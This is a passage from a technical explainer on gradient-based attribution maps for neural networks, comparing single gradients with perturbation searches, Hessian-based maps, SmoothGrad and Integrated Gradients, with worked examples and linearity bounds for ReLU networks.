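A similar formula holds for the real network. At the best penalised change δ*, the slope of the objective is zero, so for a differentiable network

$$\delta^* = \frac{\nabla f(x+\delta^*)}{2\lambda_2}$$

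*MoreauGrad* (Zhang and Farnia, 2023) builds an attribution method on this relation. It searches for the change δ* that lowers a class score the most under a squared L2 penalty. If the penalty is strong enough compared with the curvature of the score, δ* is a negative multiple of the gradient at x + δ*, the point where the search ends. Adding an L1 penalty soft-thresholds that gradient. The full search and the shortcut therefore both return a gradient, taken at x + δ* in the search and at x in the shortcut. As the L2 penalty gets stronger, δ* shrinks and the two maps become the same.

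### What gradient times input measures

Many heatmaps show the product xᵢgᵢ instead of the derivative gᵢ alone. Setting input i to zero means δᵢ = −xᵢ, which changes the output by −xᵢgᵢ in the linear approximation. Gradient times input therefore estimates how much the output would fall without that input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*. It approximates occlusion with a zero baseline, whereas the gradient alone approximates the search.

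Suppose the three inputs in the example are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each by its derivative gives 1.5, −0.4 and 0. By this measure the first input matters most, although an L1 search would change only the second. If black is stored as zero, the product for a black pixel is zero however large the derivative. In a picture of a white handwritten 0 on a black background, brightening the centre might sharply lower the score for "zero". The gradient would show this, but gradient times input gives the centre no importance because there is nothing there to remove. What zero means also depends on how the images are preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image, so zero in their network means the average colour at that position, not black.

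Gradient times input also gives the solution to a search if the budget limits relative changes. When each input may grow or shrink by at most 1% of its current value, input i contributes 0.01|xᵢgᵢ| to the increase in output. For the investor from earlier, putting 1% more into the first investment adds 1,050 dollars to the final capital and putting 1% more into the second adds 100, although an extra dollar adds more in the second.

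A text network receives each word as a vector, called its embedding. The dot product of the embedding and the output's gradient with respect to it gives one value per word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient a measure of sensitivity and the product a measure of saliency. A model can be very sensitive to changes in a word that contributes little to the current prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of map separately for this reason. For example, a test that deletes pixels and records the drop in output measures what gradient times input estimates, so a plain gradient map is at a disadvantage.

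The products of gradient and input sum exactly to the output, f(x), in ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their weighted sums. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this property, called completeness, in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as holding for gradient times input only if the function is linear, which is too strict. In these bias-free networks, the products also equal the result of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. That method, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages gradients along a path from a baseline and normally needs about 20 to 300 of them. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the bias terms had surprisingly little effect on accuracy in two application areas.

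However, the entries can add up to the correct total even when some of them are wrong. For example, f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) has output 6 and gradient (2, 0) at (3, 1). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 and 0, which add up to the output. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 5, from 6 to 1, because the first ReLU's output reaches zero when x₁ is still 0.5.

With bias terms, even the total can be wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example where the output is 0.1 when two inputs are both −1, and 0.5 when both are zero. The inputs together lower the output by 0.4, but they have switched off a ReLU neuron, so both derivatives are zero and so are both products of gradient and input. Something similar seems to happen in a network they trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient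 times input misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, finds both patterns.

### The cost of the shortcut

Each of these maps needs one forward pass and one backward pass. There is no step size to tune, and restarts are unnecessary because the linear problem has no misleading local peaks. The L2 and L-infinity solutions are the first step of projected gradient ascent from δ = 0, with a step size equal to the whole budget. For a fixed network and photograph, the gradient map is also the same every time, unlike a searched one. Retraining can still change it. Ye and Farnia trained networks on two separate parts of the same image collection and got different gradient maps for the same photograph.

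One gradient also gives the linear solution for every norm and every budget ε. When ε changes, this solution only needs rescaling, whereas a search has to start again. The predicted gain is proportional to the budget, so it can exceed what the unit can output. For example, if the unit is a class probability of 0.9 and the linear gain is 0.1, doubling the budget gives an impossible predicted probability of 1.1.

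## When is the gradient's answer close to the true maximum?

The linear approximation can predict a probability of 1.1 because it assumes the gradient stays the same as the input moves. A limit on how fast the gradient changes therefore limits the error of the one-step answer. Suppose the allowed changes form an L2 ball of radius ε around x, and inside it the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, as Sinha and colleagues assumed for the penalised problem. Let G be the length of the gradient g at x. The one-step perturbation is then εg/G, and the linear approximation predicts a gain of εG.

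### One guarantee for the output and one for the map

After the input has moved a distance t, the slope along its path differs from the initial slope by at most Lt. Over a path of length ε, these differences add up to at most Lε²/2. The true maximum can exceed the highest linear prediction by at most this amount, and the one-step output can fall below it by at most the same amount:

$$f(x+\delta^*) \le f(x)+\epsilon G+\tfrac{1}{2}L\epsilon^2, \qquad f\!\left(x+\tfrac{\epsilon g}{G}\right) \ge f(x)+\epsilon G-\tfrac{1}{2}L\epsilon^2$$

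The one-step perturbation therefore falls short of the best one by at most Lε².

The second guarantee is about direction, and it needs Lε to be smaller than G. The gradient then can't be zero anywhere in the ball, because it differs from g by at most Lε. There is always a way uphill from a point inside the ball, so the maximum must lie on the surface. The gradient there has to point straight outwards, since otherwise sliding along the surface would raise the output further. The best change δ* therefore has the same direction as the gradient at x + δ*, which is a vector within Lε of g. The largest angle θ that such a vector can make with g satisfies

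$$\sin\theta = \frac{L\epsilon}{G}$$

so the sine of the angle between the best change and the gradient is at most Lε/G.

The same ratio limits the shortfall as a fraction of the predicted gain, because Lε² divided by εG is Lε/G. For the gradient (3, −4, 0) from the earlier example, G is 5. If L is 10 and the budget is 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. The one-step perturbation falls short of the best change by at most 0.1, compared with a predicted gain of 0.5, and the best change lies within 11.5 degrees of the gradient. With a budget of 0.25, the shortfall can reach 0.625, compared with a predicted gain of 1.25, and the angle can reach 30 degrees. With a budget of 0.5 or more, there is no guarantee about the direction.

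A heatmap needs the second guarantee as well as the first, because two very different changes can raise the output by nearly the same amount. Consider the function

$$f(x) = a x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2^2 - x_1^2)$$

at the origin, where the gradient is (a, 0) and L is 1. With a = 1 and a budget of 0.707, the one-step perturbation puts everything into x₁ and gains 0.457. The best change moves both inputs by 0.5 and gains 0.5. One step thus achieves 91% of the possible gain, but its map gives x₂ no importance when x₂ should count as much as x₁. The angle between the two changes is 45 degrees, exactly the limit set by the second guarantee.

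With a = 0.001 and a budget of 0.1, one gradient step lowers the output by 0.0049, while the best change raises it by 0.0050, almost entirely by changing x₂. The shortfall of 0.0099 is close to the limit of 0.01. It is negligible for a logit of 10, but the map highlights the wrong input.

A small angle guarantees that the map is close to right as a whole, but a single bright dot could still be wrong. If a photograph's map has length one, its 150,528 values have a typical size of about 1/388. An angle of 11.5 degrees allows an error of length 0.2. If almost all of that error fell on one value, the error there could be nearly 80 times the typical size.

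### ReLU networks are exact until they cross a boundary

If the gradient of a ReLU network jumps somewhere in the ball, no finite L holds for that ball. But a logit is exactly linear within each linear region, so if the whole ball fits into the region around x, the one-step perturbation is the best one and the predicted gain is exact. Error arises only when the ball extends into other regions.

Both guarantees have versions that allow the gradient to jump. Let D be the largest difference between g and the gradient at any other point in the ball. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses the fact that the linear approximation is then wrong by at most εD, which limits the shortfall to 2εD. The angle argument still works if D is smaller than G, and gives a sine of at most D/G. If the best point lies on a boundary between regions,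 a weighted average of the neighbouring gradients replaces the gradient there, and it also differs from g by at most D. So crossing a boundary does little harm if the gradient on the other side is similar.

In the next example it is very different:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

At the input (1, 0.2), the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the gradient is (1, 0). The second neuron switches on when x₂ has risen by 0.3, so a ball with a radius of up to 0.3 stays within one region. Beyond the boundary, the gradient is (1, 3), which has length √10. The best change there points in this direction and gains ε√10 − 0.9. The 0.9 is subtracted because the second neuron, which has a slope of 3, adds nothing over the first 0.3 of the rise in x₂. The gain from this change exceeds the one-step gain of ε when ε is greater than 0.9/(√10 − 1), or about 0.416.

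| Budget ε | One-step gain | Best gain | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.428 | (0.13, 0.40) |
| 1 | 1 | 2.26 | (0.32, 0.95) |

For budgets between 0.3 and 0.416, the ball of allowed changes reaches into the second region, but the gradient's answer is still the best. Just above 0.416, the best direction jumps by 72 degrees, yet a single gradient step still raises the output almost as much as the best change does. With a budget of 1, x₂ contributes 1.95 of the maximum increase of 2.26, but the gradient gives it zero importance.

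The same kind of switch occurs in the search for the smallest input change that alters a classification. As *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, that problem has a single simple solution on each linear region of a ReLU network. The problem is difficult because the nearest point can move to another region or to an edge where regions meet.

### Extra steps may not help

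Projected gradient ascent can't find the better answer if it starts at (1, 0.2). The gradient there is (1, 0), so the first step changes only x₁. The second neuron stays off, so the gradient doesn't change and every later step also changes only x₁. With a budget of 1, the search ends at (2, 0.2) whether it takes one large step or a thousand small ones. So if one step and a long search agree, that is weak evidence that either has found the maximum.

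Random restarts solve the problem here. About 31% of the starting points in the disc of radius 1 have the second neuron switched on, and the search climbs to 2.26 from any of them, so ten restarts have about a 98% chance of reaching that value. The odds are much worse in a photograph's input space if the switched-off neuron depends on a single direction. A random change of length ε typically moves only ε/388 in any given direction, but switching the neuron on would take a move of 0.3ε, more than 100 times as far.

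More steps do help when following the gradient crosses the boundary. Suppose the second neuron also responds to x₁, so that its term is 3·ReLU(x₂ + 0.5x₁ − 1). At (1, 0.2) it is still off and the gradient is still (1, 0), but raising x₁ by more than 0.6 switches it on. One step with a budget of 1 gains 1.6. With the same budget, a search with smaller steps crosses the boundary, recomputes the gradient as (2.5, 3), changes direction and gains 3.0.

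Another option is to choose the regions first. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) combines random exploration with local search and solves the problem on a small number of linear regions, since checking all of them is infeasible. This can reach regions that can't be identified from the gradient at x, but it may miss the best one.

### Saturation

When an output saturates (flattens out), its gradient is close to zero, so the ratio Lε/G can be large even for a small budget. In the example above, the second neuron is saturated at zero, which hides the importance of x₂.

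When a softmax is saturated, the gradient can greatly underestimate the largest possible increase and still give the right direction. Suppose a network has two classes and the unit is the probability of one class, whose logit is 6.9 below the other's, so its probability is 0.001. If the difference between the logits is linear in the input, with a gradient of length 5, an input change of length 2 can raise this class's logit by 10 relative to the other's, and its probability to 0.957. The linear approximation of the probability predicts only 0.011. The gradient's direction is still exactly right, because the probability rises whenever the logit difference does, and their gradients are parallel.

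So the gain can be wrong by a factor of almost 100 even when the map is perfect after rescaling. A saturated neuron inside the network is worse for attribution, because it can remove some inputs from the gradient and leave others, and rescaling the map can't restore the missing inputs.

### Real budgets cross many boundaries

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. For each neuron, the difference between its total input and its switching point is divided by the length of that total input's gradient, and the smallest result is the distance. In the two-neuron example, the results are 1 for the first neuron and 0.3 for the second, so the nearest boundary is 0.3 away.

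They measured this distance at 10,000 random points while training fully connected networks on handwritten digits. It stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, n is 192 and the range is about 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one or two grey levels out of 255 can be enough to leave the region.

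The regions first grew during training and then shrank. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern for upper bounds on the number of regions near a data point, and finds relatively few regions within a small radius of the point.

These distances limit what exact linearity can guarantee. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) proves that a gradient step changes a two-class ReLU classifier's decision if the linear region around x extends far enough. With an output of 2 and a gradient of length 5, the step must be slightly longer than 0.4, and the region's nearest boundary must be further away than that. The regions that Hanin and Rolnick measured are about 50 times too small. Large image classifiers have far more neurons, and changing every colour value of a photograph by 3/255 gives a change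 with an L2 length of 4.6, which almost certainly crosses many boundaries.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) count these crossings exactly along a straight line. Their algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a neuron's total input passes zero. This often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. They found that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the gradient's sign than in a random direction. They conclude that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

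This refutes exact linearity, but a count of boundaries doesn't measure how much the gradient changes at each one. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) partly addresses this with a bound that relates the density of boundaries to the output's total variation, which measures how much the output rises and falls over the input space. The gradient's answer can still be good when the input change crosses thousands of boundaries, as long as the gradient stays similar across them.

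### Random networks are nearly linear at the right distance

In networks with random weights, this is what happens. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

where k is the number of neurons, ψ is the nonlinear step, each weight vector wⱼ is random with a length of about 1, and each aⱼ is randomly +1 or −1. The input has d coordinates and a length of √d, and the sign of f determines the class.

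With high probability, f(x) and its gradient both have size around 1, so a step of roughly constant length should be enough to change the sign of f. This step is tiny compared with the input, which has length √d. For a smooth ψ, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors, so Lε/G is also about 1/√d for such a step. This ratio shrinks as d grows, which makes the linear prediction reliable, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that a single gradient step flips the class with high probability.

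They also prove this for ReLU, where the gradient is not smooth at very short distances but is close to constant at the intermediate, or mesoscopic, distances where adversarial examples lie. A rough calculation shows why. An input with the dimensions of a photograph has a length of 388, so a sideways step of length 1 turns its direction by 0.15 degrees. This switches about 820 out of a million random neurons on or off. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length 0.001, and because these vectors point in random directions, their sum has a length of only about 0.03. The gradient has a length of 0.71, so the step changes it by about 4%.

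Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks of each size and tested 100 inputs on each. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped all 10,000 cases. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, but needed larger d and k. The flips alone are weak evidence at the low end of this range, because the step-size limit allowed steps longer than the input. The step lengths are stronger evidence, because the smallest step that worked stayed about the same length as d grew, while the input became longer.

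Bartlett and colleagues extended the theorem to deeper ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. Their proof requires the narrowest layer's width to be at least the 240th power of a multiple of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent grows with depth. No real network comes close to meeting this condition. They also prove that a random network that is deep enough relative to its input size is nearly constant, so it has no adversarial examples.

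Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions of an image, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that small adversarial changes exist in random convolutional ReLU networks, but the proof gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) then proved that one gradient step of constant length flips the class with a probability of at least 0.95. This result requires smooth activation functions, a fixed depth and layers that don't widen too much. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLU.

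In their proof, Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, the gradient changes by at most a third of its length within a ball big enough to contain the change that flips the class. By the angle guarantee, the best change in that ball then lies within 19.5 degrees of the gradient. This is a stronger result than the flip alone, because a change can flip the class without being close to the best one.

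### What changes when the network is trained

All these theorems require random, independent weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the effects of the switched neurons may add up instead of cancelling as they would with random weights. If the 820 neurons in the calculation above all changed the gradient in the same direction, the total change would be 0.82, more than the length of the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

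Some early measurements are encouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues made a trained network misclassify 89.4% of images by altering each with one gradient step. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) checks the linear prediction more directly. For 200 test points, it compares the predicted distance to the decision boundary, |f|/‖∇f‖, with the output along the gradient's direction. The prediction was typically accurate in a ReLU network with 938 parameters and improved in networks with 13,623 and 6.4 million. But the network classified these points differently from an average over several networks, so many of them probably lay close to the boundary, where a linear prediction only has to hold over a short distance.

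Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how the gradient changes in two large classifiers that their makers had trained to resist attacks. One classifies photographs from ImageNet, and the other classifies the small images of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. From each test image, they took 100 equal steps in a fixed direction and calculated

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+v)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

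at each point x + v. The full path changed no value by more than 4/255 for ImageNet or 8/255 for CIFAR-100. In random directions, α stayed very small. In the direction of the gradient, it grew larger, because small changes accumulated from step to step. It also varied more between images. When they followed a path to an adversarial example, the actual logits stayed close to the straight lines predicted at the start, though less so for an image that was hard to attack.

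The average α was nearly the same for both classifiers, although ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many values as the other classifier's inputs. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign that near-linearity also holds in adversarial directions. By their definition, though, α should tend towards zero as the input gets larger. The classifiers also differed in architecture, and the limit on the input change was half as large for one as for the other, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of input size. Both classifiers were trained against attacks, which changes how well gradients line up from one point to the next, so ordinary classifiers may be less linear.

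A further weakness of α for attribution is that it covers only a single line. It resembles the ratio D/G in the angle guarantee, but D is the largest change anywhere in the ball. A low α shows that the linear approximation predicts the effect of the one-step perturbation well, but it doesn't rule out a better perturbation in another direction. In the two-neuron example, α is zero all along the gradient's direction, yet with a budget of 1, a step in that direction achieves less than half of the possible gain.

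Melamed and colleagues also prove a theorem about trained two-layer networks with smooth nonlinear steps. If the training data lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, the network is nearly linear in the directions at right angles to it, because the first-layer weights in those directions keep their random starting values throughout training. For example, if a corner pixel is black, stored as zero, in every training image, training doesn't change the first-layer weights on that pixel. The theorem therefore extends the results for random networks only to directions in which the network has learned nothing.

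The MALT attack uses near-linearity to choose which wrong class to steer a classifier toward. Attackers usually choose the classes with the next-highest logits. MALT instead looks for the classes that would be closest if the network were linear. It calculates each distance by dividing the gap between the current class's logit and the other class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. A class that is 3 behind but catches up at a rate of 3 per unit of distance is 1 unit away, while one that is 2 behind and catches up at a rate of 1 is 2 units away. In two of the photographs that only MALT attacked successfully, the target classes had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits.

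MALT scores 100 classes this way and runs a 100-step search for each of the best nine. On five ImageNet classifiers, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, could break, and on a few more. For the strongest classifier, it lowered the accuracy under attack from 59.90% to 59.84%. It was also about five times faster, with at most 1,900 passes per image instead of 9,727. But 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes belong to an attack that uses no gradients and that MALT leaves out, so the speed-up doesn't measure linearity. Better evidence of linearity is that MALT used gradients at the original image to find useful targets that couldn't be found from the logits. MALT uses the linear approximation only to choose the class, though, and finds the input change by search. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a second-order approximation might choose the class even better.

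## Do curvature terms or averaged gradients improve on a single gradient?

A single gradient is unreliable when the gradient changes within the perturbation budget. One remedy is a second-order approximation, which includes the rate of that change. Another is to average gradients taken at inputs other than x.

### Adding curvature to the linear problem

The next term of the Taylor expansion uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives at x. With a squared penalty on size, the problem becomes

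$$\max_{\delta}\; g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta - \lambda_2\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$\delta = (2\lambda_2 I - H)^{-1} g$$

where I is the identity matrix. Without H, this is the scaled gradient g/(2λ₂) from before.

The solution is a maximum only if λ₂ is more than half of L, the largest eigenvalue of H. When the input moves a distance t along the matching eigenvector, curvature adds ½Lt² to the objective and the penalty subtracts λ₂t². If λ₂ is below L/2, the objective therefore grows without limit and no best change exists. A λ₂ above L/2 gives the objective a single peak, as in the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues.

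A penalty strong enough to make the problem solvable also hides interactions at points where the gradient is zero. For f = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), the Hessian correctly shows that the two inputs interact, but g is zero, so the formula returns δ = 0.

For a photograph, H has 150,528² entries, about 23 billion, and would take up roughly 91 gigabytes. Singla and colleagues avoid storing it. Each gradient step on the objective needs only g + Hδ − 2λ₂δ, and a program can compute Hδ without building H. To find Hv for a fixed vector v, it computes the gradient, takes the dot product with v, and differentiates the result with a second backward pass. For f = x₁²x₂ and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 2x₁x₂, and its gradient (2x₂, 2x₁) is the first column of H. Pearlmutter showed in 1994 that a Hessian-vector product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

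Another way to estimate L is to repeatedly multiply a random vector by H and rescale it. Singla and colleagues used ten of these multiplications and then ten gradient steps, so one second-order map takes roughly as much computation as 20 gradients.

### The Hessian of a ReLU classifier's loss

When the target is the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network, H has a simple formula. Within a linear region, the logits are S = Wᵀx + b, where column wᵢ of W is the input gradient of logit i. Let p be the vector of class probabilities, and let y contain a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, so the chain rule gives

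$$g = W(p-y)$$

As the input moves within the region, W and y stay the same and only p changes. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own logit is pᵢ − pᵢ², and with respect to another logit j it is −pᵢpⱼ. Applying the chain rule again gives

$$H = W\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top}$$

The curvature doesn't depend on which class is labeled correct. For any direction v, vᵀHv is the variance of wᵢ·v when class i is drawn with probability pᵢ. A variance can't be negative, so within a region the loss rises by at least as much as the linear approximation predicts.

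The formula also gives all the eigenvalues of H from a matrix with one row and column per class. Singla and colleagues' full decomposition took about 4.2 seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### When curvature leaves the map unchanged

With two classes, the second-order map is always the same as the gradient map after rescaling. Let the labelled class have probability p₁, and let d = w₁ − w₂. Then

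$$g = -(1-p_1)\,d, \qquad H = p_1(1-p_1)\,dd^{\top} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\,gg^{\top}$$

H acts only along the direction of the gradient, so adding it makes the change longer without turning it. This holds at any confidence.

Singla and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes. If the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and the number of classes c is large, H is nearly rank one (it acts almost entirely along a single direction), and that direction is parallel to the gradient. Their proof assumes that the other classes all have the same small probability. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then splits into a rank-one part, which produces the gradient's direction, and a remainder √(c−2)/c times as large, which is 28% for 10 classes and 3% for 1,000.

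Real classifiers rarely spread the remaining probability so evenly. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.99 for "pomeranian" and 0.008 and 0.002 for two similar breeds, and the three logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The second eigenvalue of H is then 16% of the first, and adding 997 classes with zero probability wouldn't reduce it.

At low confidence the two maps can differ, as a three-class example shows. Let the probabilities be 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, let the first class be the label, and let each of three inputs feed one logit with a weight of 1. W is then the identity matrix, the gradient is (−0.6, 0.35, 0.25), and

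$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & -0.14 & -0.10 \\ -0.14 & 0.2275 & -0.0875 \\ -0.10 & -0.0875 & 0.1875 \end{pmatrix}$$

H has eigenvalues 0.375, 0.28 and 0, so it is far from rank one. The eigenvector for 0.375 points along (8, −7, −1), at 18 degrees to the line of the gradient. The penalty must exceed 0.1875, and as it approaches that limit, the best change turns towards this eigenvector.

| Penalty λ₂ | Best change, rescaled so that the first entry is −0.6 | Angle to the gradient | Length before rescaling |
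|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, 0.36, 0.24) | 0.9° | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | (−0.6, 0.40, 0.20) | 5.1° | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.12) | 14.1° | 28 |

With λ₂ = 0.2, the third input loses more than half of its importance relative to the first. But the input change is now too large for the second-order approximation to be accurate. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 169, while the actual rise is 38 even if the logits stay linear. Curvature alters the map most when the approximation is least reliable.

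### What the ImageNet test measured

Singla and colleagues compared the two maps on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, leaving out the L1 penalty to isolate the effect of H. They scaled both maps to the same length and measured the distance between them. The maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and often differed when it wasn't. The pattern was similar for a network with sigmoid nonlinearities, which is not piecewise linear.

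This agrees with the theorem, but the choice of penalty could also explain it. They set λ₂ to L/2 + 10, because with a smaller margin, numerical errors in L sometimes left the objective without a single peak. The sine of the angle between the two maps is then at most L/(L + 40). L is at most (1 − p₁)D², where D is the largest distance between the predicted class's logit gradient and that of any other class. If D is 5 and the confidence is 99%, L is at most 0.25 and the maps are within 0.4 degrees of each other, whatever the number of classes. At 40% confidence, the angle can reach 16 degrees. So the maps would agree at high confidence even if H were nowhere near rank one, because H becomes small compared with the penalty.

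The test also didn't establish which map is better when they differ. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful when the model's confidence is low, but their comparisons by eye can't confirm it.

### A ReLU logit has no curvature to add

All the curvature in this formula comes from the softmax and the loss. The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region, so their Hessian is zero everywhere except on the boundaries, where it doesn't exist. If the unit is a logit or a neuron's total input, the second-order map is therefore the same as the gradient map. In the earlier two-input example, f = ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) at (1, 0.2), the gradient is (1, 0) and the Hessian is zero, so neither reflects the neuron that switches on when x₂ reaches 0.5.

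*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) splits the input Hessian of the loss into one part built from the logits' gradients and another built from their curvature, and treats the second as negligible. The second part is zero at a single point x in a ReLU network, but the logits' gradients can change completely as the input moves away from x, in jumps that derivatives at x don't capture.

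One solution is to smooth the network first. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU of a trained network with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^{βz})/β, which bends gradually where ReLU has a corner. With β = 5, the derivative for x₂ in the example rises from 0 to 0.55. As β increases, SoftPlus approaches ReLU and the derivative returns to zero.

### SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input

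SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, smooths the output instead of each neuron. It adds random Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to every input and averages the gradients:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+z)\right]$$

As Sarpong and Commey explain, SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at x is the average of f over the noisy inputs. A common variant averages the absolute values of the derivatives, and its result isn't the gradient of any smoothed network. If an input's derivative is 1 at half of the noisy points and −1 at the other half, SmoothGrad gives that input a score of 0, while the variant gives it 1.

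In the two-input example, noise with σ = 0.3 raises x₂ from 0.2 to above 0.5 about 16% of the time. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 3 in that region, so the averaged gradient for x₂ is 0.48, while the gradient and the Hessian at the original input both give zero. Whether averaging improves the answer depends on how far the input is allowed to move. The last two columns of the table give the increase in output from moving a distance of 0.3 or 1 in the direction of each map.

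| Map | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Gain at distance 0.3 | Gain at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Best possible change | | | 0.30 | 2.26 |

More noise helps with the large budget and hurts with the small one, where x₂ can't rise far enough to have any effect. 

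The smoothed network also has a Hessian worth using. Averaging the Hessians at noisy inputs would give zero, since nearly all of them are zero. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, instead multiply each noise vector by the gradient found at that noisy input and average the products:

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z\,\nabla f(x+z)^{\top}\right]$$

This works because systematic changes in the gradient with the noise reflect the network's curvature. In the example with σ = 0.3, the smoothed second derivative with respect to x₂ is 2.42. Maximising the smoothed second-order approximation within a distance of 1 gives a change of (0.34, 0.94), which raises the output by 2.26, almost the largest increase possible. Within a distance of 0.3, the same method raises the output by only 0.21.

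Torop and colleagues tested these approximations on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They used each approximation to compute an image change of fixed L2 length that should lower the predicted class's probability. They then measured the percentage of 200 images that kept their label, where a lower percentage means a more effective change.

| Length of the change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
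|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 69.0% | 51.5% | 41.0% | 34.0% | 21.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 42.0% | 27.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad with smoothed Hessian | 62.5% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |

Averaging gradients accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the Hessian helps a little more at short distances but hurts at the longest one. On handwritten digits, all three methods leave about 93% of labels unchanged at a perturbation length of 0.25, so the plain gradient does almost as well as the others when the change is small enough. The ordinary, unsmoothed Hessian of the softmax probability also generally made changes more effective than the gradient alone did.

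These comparisons are somewhat biased towards smoothing, because Torop and colleagues chose σ separately for each length, using other images. They suggest estimating only the leading eigenvectors of the smoothed Hessian, because the full matrix has as many entries as the ordinary Hessian and is impractical for ImageNet photographs.

### Integrated Gradients averages towards a baseline

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients taken away from x, but along a path instead of in a cloud. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′ to x:

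$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. This makes the method useful for saturated outputs. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the same as occlusion gives.

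Integrated Gradients doesn't help with the two-input example. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.2), x₂ never rises above 0.5, so Integrated Gradients gives it zero, as the gradient does. This is correct as an attribution of the current output, since x₂ contributed nothing to it. But a search looks for changes that would raise the output further, and those may lie in a direction that the path from the baseline doesn't cover.

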